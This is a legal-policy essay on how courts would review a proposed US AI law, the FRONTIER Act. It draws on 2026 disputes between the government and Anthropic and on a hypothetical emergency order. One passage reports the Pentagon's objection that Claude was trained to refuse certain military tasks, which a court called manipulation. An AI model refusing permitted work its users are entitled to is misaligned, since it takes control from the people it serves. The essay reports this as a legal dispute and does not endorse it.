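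The ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish a named party without a trial, would matter if Congress singled out a company. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named officials whom a House committee had accused of subversion. But in 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that banned the Russian company Kaspersky's software from government computers by name, because its purpose was to protect the computers. The court later rejected TikTok's attainder claim on similar grounds. Courts would be more likely to strike down a law suspending Anthropic's models by name if members of Congress had spent the debate denouncing the company. A law that set a threshold any company could cross would be much safer from an attainder challenge, even if only five companies had crossed it.

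Criminal penalties need clearer wording. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk or to decide how much risk was enough for the clause to apply. A 20-year sentence for building something that "could lead to" superintelligence is open to the same objection.

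### Attacking a rule

*Loper Bright* ended the deference agencies used to receive when a statute was unclear, but Congress can still deliberately give an agency discretion by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable" in the statute. The judge then decides how far that discretion extends and whether the agency used it sensibly.

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary authority to define some terms but not others. The Under Secretary must write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, so a judge would probably accept any reasonable criteria. The bill grants no similar authority over "attributable" in its spending test, so the Under Secretary could publish an interpretation of that word, but a judge could disagree with it.

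The nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to give the agency an intelligible principle, is a smaller obstacle. The Supreme Court last used it to strike down a statute in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the challengers argued that a law letting the FCC raise money from telephone companies had to cap the amount. Six justices disagreed, because Congress had told the agency to raise what was "sufficient" for described services, which meant neither less nor more than those services required. Under that reasoning, the FRONTIER Act's standard for verifiers, that a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, would probably survive. The standard is hard to apply, but the Court has accepted vaguer ones, including the "public interest" for radio licences.

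The major questions doctrine limits old statutes more than new ones. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and Trump read that word to include taxing them. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices reached the same result by ordinary interpretation of the text.

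A president who wanted to license AI models at home under an emergency or export law could therefore lose in court whether or not judges apply the doctrine. An article in War on the Rocks argues that if courts apply the doctrine to AI, clear authorization from Congress will be the only durable basis for federal remedies. The tariff decision came about ten months after the first lawsuits, and the government kept collecting the tariffs during that time. Importers could ask for refunds, but a developer that had to delay a launch during a similar lawsuit couldn't get the time back.

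Agencies also lose cases for the more ordinary reason that they fail to explain their decisions. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court overturned the repeal in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), partly because officials had never considered requiring airbags alone. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices halted an air-pollution plan because the agency had not properly answered comments about what would happen if some states dropped out. An AI agency that had to finish three sets of rules in 180 days could easily leave a good comment unanswered.

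If the agency does explain itself, judges usually defer to its technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation. The Court upheld this unanimously and wrote that judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told lower courts to defer to a federal board that had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after a study of more than 3,600 pages.

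These precedents would help an AI regulator, but less than they seem to. Both involved a law that requires agencies to study environmental harm but lets them go ahead anyway. The agencies had also built long records, while an AI office might have three weeks of tests. Judges defer to agencies' predictions but interpret the statute themselves. If evaluators found that a model raised a beginner's chance of making a toxin from 5 to 15 percent, a court would probably accept the figure, but it would decide for itself whether that made a catastrophe "impending".

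In 1980, regulators defended a cut in the workplace limit for benzene from ten parts per million to one before the Supreme Court, reasoning that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe. The Court struck down the new limit because they had not first found that the old one left a significant risk. The lead opinion accepted that regulators could make cautious assumptions where the science was uncertain. An agency that regulated AI because of general alarm would have the same problem, but modest, specific test results might be enough to avoid it.

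A developer can also wait years before challenging a rule. The general time limit is six years. Since *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), that period starts when the rule first injures the challenger, so a company founded in 2033 could challenge a rule issued in 2027. The FRONTIER Act creates a special route to court only for emergency orders. The Clean Air Act, by comparison, generally gives challengers 60 days and sends disputes over national rules to the D.C. Circuit.

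### Two designations and an export order

Anthropic's disputes with the government in 2026 are the best evidence of how judges handle action against a single AI developer. The company refused to let the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, and contractors had to stop using its products in the department's work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge its actions in two courts.

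Anthropic had filed its California complaint by March 9, according to TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26 and again, after a full review, on August 27. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim". The statute covered sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith was not one. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'* (Dent, 2026) quotes her as writing that national security is "not a blank check" for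 punishing critics.

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way and refused to suspend the second designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

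The second statute is worded more broadly, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

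So Congress's definitions in the two statutes strongly influenced which side won, which supports the argument for clear text. The choice of court probably mattered too, since Lin saw retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a customer rejecting a supplier over a contract term.

No court ruled on the June export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied, but a customer sued. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Legion asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary ruling.

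On June 26, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it rescinded the whole order (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But the department "reserves the right to reevaluate". Legion dropped its lawsuit within days (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

Legion would have had a hard time anyway. The export-control law exempts the department's decisions from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets courts overturn arbitrary ones, so Legion would have had to argue that the department had no power over a cloud service or had violated the Constitution. The first argument was reasonable. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the order's legal basis plausible but notes that the House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under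 the controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had.

Challenges under the FRONTIER Act would go to the federal district court in Washington, which also heard an older case that is useful for comparison. In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a list of military-linked companies. A judge found the evidence thin, since much of it was the company's investment plans and an award to its founder, and blocked the listing.

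| Government action | First interim ruling | Final ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon lists Xiaomi, January 2021 | Day 57, for Xiaomi | None, because the Pentagon backed down |
| Pentagon designates Anthropic, March 2026 (California) | Day 23, for Anthropic | Day 177, for Anthropic |
| Pentagon designates Anthropic, March 2026 (D.C. Circuit) | Day 36, for the government | Day 206, for the government |
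| Commerce restricts Fable 5, June 2026 | None | None, because Commerce rescinded the order on day 18 |

### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would replace improvised orders of this kind with a procedure. A provisional order would require only the Commerce Secretary's preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", while a final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons.

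Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on an invented developer called Dogwood. The danger seems so urgent that the Secretary gives no warning, which the bill allows if the Secretary justifies it in writing.

| Day | What happens | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect | Hear only certain constitutional claims |
| 10 | Last day for Dogwood to ask for a hearing, which it does | The same |
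| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide | The same |
| 45 | The Secretary issues a final order just before the provisional one lapses | Review both orders |
| 46 | Dogwood sues in the federal district court in Washington | Begin the case |
| 56 | Last day for the judge to set a schedule | Rule at any time after this, with no deadline |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | Review any renewal |
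| 225 | A first renewal lapses | Review any further renewal |

Dogwood can bring some of these dates forward. A provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision if that date falls before day 45. If Dogwood applied on day 1, the Secretary would have to decide by day 31 and issue any final order by day 38. Dogwood could also apply to have the order rescinded, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

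If Dogwood ignored the order, it would owe up to $10 million a day, assuming one violation a day, or up to $450 million over the 45 days of the provisional order and $1.35 billion over all 135 days. A model that earned more than $10 million a day could make money despite the fine, so the bill also lets a judge order compliance and makes a willful violation punishable by up to ten years in prison.

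**Whether a judge would rule in time.** After Dogwood sues, the judge has 89 days before the final order lapses. If the case took 171 days, as the California case did from complaint to final ruling, the judge would rule on day 217, near the end of the first renewal. At the D.C. Circuit's pace in the TikTok case, the ruling would come on day 259, after that renewal had lapsed. The judge would have to rule much faster than either court did for the decision to affect the original order.

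A ruling can still be useful after the order it reviews has expired. In the 1970s the Securities and Exchange Commission kept a Canadian company's shares off the market for more than a year by issuing one ten-day suspension after another. The suspensions had ended by the time *SEC v. Sloan* reached the Supreme Court in 1978. The Court decided the case anyway, because such short orders could otherwise always expire before review, and held that the commission couldn't keep repeating them on the same facts. The FRONTIER Act has a similar ban for provisional orders. It doesn't limit how many times a final order can be renewed, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

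Interim relief would normally solve the problem of delay. A judge can usually suspend a government action if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and if the balance of harms and the public interest favour suspension. Anthropic got such a ruling in California 17 days after it sued, and Xiaomi got one after 42 days. At a similar pace, Dogwood would have relief between day 63 and day 88.

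But the House text lets the judge suspend a final order "only if the court determines" that the order is arbitrary or unlawful. Under a literal reading, a judge who thought Dogwood would probably win could not suspend the order until certain. Dogwood would point to another clause, under which a lawsuit does not pause the order "unless the district court orders otherwise". The two clauses conflict, and the parties could spend the first months of the first case arguing about which one controls, so Congress should specify this in the text.

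A court can examine a provisional order only after a final order exists, so a provisional order that never leads to a final one would go unreviewed. If the Secretary let the first order run for 45 days and then dropped the matter, Dogwood could lose six weeks of sales without any judge asking whether the evidence was real.

The exception for constitutional claims covers only a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional. Anthropic won in California with a different argument, that officials had used a power to punish speech. A court might still hear that argument from Dogwood, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak very clearly to bar constitutional claims. It would be simpler to include retaliation in the exception.

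The prison term makes the gap more serious. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court held that the government can't base a criminal conviction on an administrative order the defendant never had a fair chance to challenge. A Dogwood engineer who kept the model running on day 20 would have a good defence if no final order followed.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. So a model that creates a material risk today may meet the test even if the harm is years away. A judge would probably try to give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but the definition makes that hard. Congress could fix this by requiring that the harm itself be likely to begin before ordinary review could deal with it.

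The clause on technical evidence also gives a Secretary who wants to stay flexible a reason not to publish any methods. Before making a finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary has published. If there are none, the Secretary doesn't have to prepare an assessment.

The hearing is more protective. Dogwood must receive all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as the burden of justifying the order, which sounds heavier. Courts have not worked out what "adequate" requires, and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. Still, in June Anthropic got only verbal evidence and no hearing, and White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the company's safeguards on any frontier model.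 Under section 8, the order would have had to state from the start what Dogwood must do to end it.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. The protection depends on the government giving its real reason. An official who used export controls and mentioned only foreign access could claim that section 8 didn't apply. Judges seldom look behind a stated reason, though the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.

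### Why fines end up before a jury

The SEC fined George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before an in-house judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had a right to a jury in federal court. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials for the kinds of claims that English common-law courts used to hear, and the SEC's claim closely resembled ordinary fraud, which was one of them.

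An AI agency that fined a developer for lying in a safety report would be in much the same position as the SEC in *Jarkesy*. A fine for sending an incident report after 80 hours instead of 72 has no common-law equivalent. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let officials impose fines without a jury for breaking new workplace-safety rules, and the majority in *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. Congress can avoid uncertainty about when a jury is required by making the government sue in court. The FRONTIER Act does this, and for emergency orders only the Attorney General can bring the case.

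This delays the fine but not the suspension, which takes effect when the Secretary serves it. Under an older precedent, the jury would decide whether Dogwood broke the order, and the judge would set the amount of the fine. Dogwood couldn't argue to the jury that the final order was invalid, because the bill reserves that question for the separate review case.

The larger drawback is that the president could control enforcement. An independent commission could once pursue a fine before its own judges even if the president objected. Under the bill, a president who sided with Dogwood could tell the Attorney General not to sue. State attorneys general could sue over many of the bill's ordinary duties, but not over violations of an emergency order.

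### What judges add and what waiting costs

The case for strong review rests on what happened in 2026. Officials imposed severe measures on one company twice in four months, and a judge found retaliation in the first dispute. In the second, the two sides never agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to supply standards and a process.

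Judicial review benefits the public as well as firms. Officials who know that a judge will read their reasons have to write some down, and the public can read them too unless they are secret.

The case against court review is that judges can also be wrong, and may know much less than the evaluators. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that national security concerns don't rule out judicial review but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty about a supplier that reserved control over how its product was used. Judges in the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether training a model to refuse tasks "manipulates" it. The majority relied on the department's account of Claude's behavior, even though Anthropic had since resolved some of the refusals. Such deference keeps judges out of technical arguments but gives a company little protection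 if the department is wrong.

A hypothetical calculation shows why deciding whether to stay an order is hard even for a judge who doubts the government. Suppose the judge thinks Dogwood's model is 80 percent likely to be safe. Blocking a safe model costs Dogwood and its customers $20 million a day. If the model is dangerous, each day of use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm, an expected loss of $100 million a day. Keeping the order in force therefore costs 80 percent of $20 million, or $16 million a day on average. Lifting it costs 20 percent of $100 million, or $20 million a day, so the judge should leave the order in place even while believing it is probably a mistake.

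That result depends on figures nobody can measure well, and the government will tend to offer high estimates of the danger. If judges accepted them every time, no developer would get a stay. A partial stay often makes more sense. If giving access only to vetted customers removed nine-tenths of the danger and half of the commercial loss, the judge could allow that access and keep the public release on hold. The expected daily cost would fall to $8 million in lost business plus $2 million in risk. Commerce did something like this when it restored vetted organizations' access to Mythos 5 four days before it dropped the June order.

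### Choices for the drafters

| Choice | FRONTIER Act | An alternative | What the alternative would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | Straight to the D.C. Circuit, as for TikTok | One round fewer, but no witnesses |
| Deadline | A schedule within ten days, none for the ruling | The order ends unless a judge extends it | Delay would hurt the government's position |
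| Standard of review | Whether the order is arbitrary or unlawful | Whether the judge finds the danger more likely than not | More protection from thin evidence, harder technical work for judges |
| Stays | Apparently only after the judge finds the order unlawful | The usual test, with a preference for partial stays | Relief within weeks |
| Secret evidence | Disclosure to the developer at the hearing, no rule for court | Cleared lawyers and a technical adviser for the judge | Someone could contest the evidence |
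| Failure to act | No special route | A petition that the Secretary must answer | Judges could review a refusal |

The deadline matters more than the choice of court. Appeals judges work from a written record, so sending cases straight to them saves months only if the Secretary's hearing has already produced a good record. A single district judge, by contrast, can hear an evaluator testify within a week.

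Congress could tell judges to rule within 30 days, but it could do little to enforce that deadline. It could instead require the government to go to court, as the Federal Trade Commission must do to get an injunction when it wants to stop a large merger from closing during its own proceedings. An AI statute could let the Secretary act alone for 45 days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Government lawyers would then have a strong reason to file early with a complete record. A dangerous model could return to the market if the judge hadn't ruled in time, so the statute should allow one short extension while the judge decides. The article in War on the Rocks would likewise keep the burden of proof on the government throughout.

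A disclosure rule is not enough to handle secret evidence, because section 8 makes no exception for classified material at the hearing. A Secretary required to disclose such material might leave out the best evidence, or refuse to share it and invite a lawsuit. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind a president's order to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, but not the classified evidence. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court based its decision on the public record alone, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad it had. That worked because the government could make its case in public, which may be impossible if the crucial fact is how a model improved on a nerve agent.

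Since 2015, judges on the court that approves intelligence surveillance have been able to appoint outsiders with security clearances, including technical experts, to argue against the government or explain the technology. This approach would transfer fairly well to AI cases, where a judge could appoint an evaluator who had worked for neither the developer nor the Commerce Department. Because so few people are qualified, Congress would have to set up a list of evaluators before the first emergency.

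Most of these choices protect a developer from too much government action. People who worry that the government will do too little have a much weaker position in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection wanted the FDA to act against the unapproved use of the drugs, but the Supreme Court held that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Under Section 8, the Secretary "may" issue an order, so nobody could force the Secretary to issue one. In 2025, Trump declined to enforce the TikTok law even though the Supreme Court had ruled it constitutional.

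Missed deadlines are easier to challenge, because a court can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires. If the Under Secretary failed to issue licensing rules within 180 days, someone could sue, but they would need standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. A small added chance of dying in an AI catastrophe may not be enough. An auditing firm that couldn't get a licence would have a much stronger claim to standing. States can sometimes establish standing more easily than individuals. In 2007, the Supreme Court allowed Massachusetts to challenge the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The Court required the agency to give reasons based on the statute, but didn't order it to regulate.

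Congress could use that approach for emergencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has no deadline for answering when an independent verification organization warns of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's reports to Congress cover orders the Secretary issues but not warnings the Secretary rejects. A short amendment could require a written answer within seven days, with a copy to Congress, and let a state attorney general ask the court in Washington to review a refusal. The judge could send a badly reasoned refusal back to the Secretary within days without deciding whether the AI model was dangerous.
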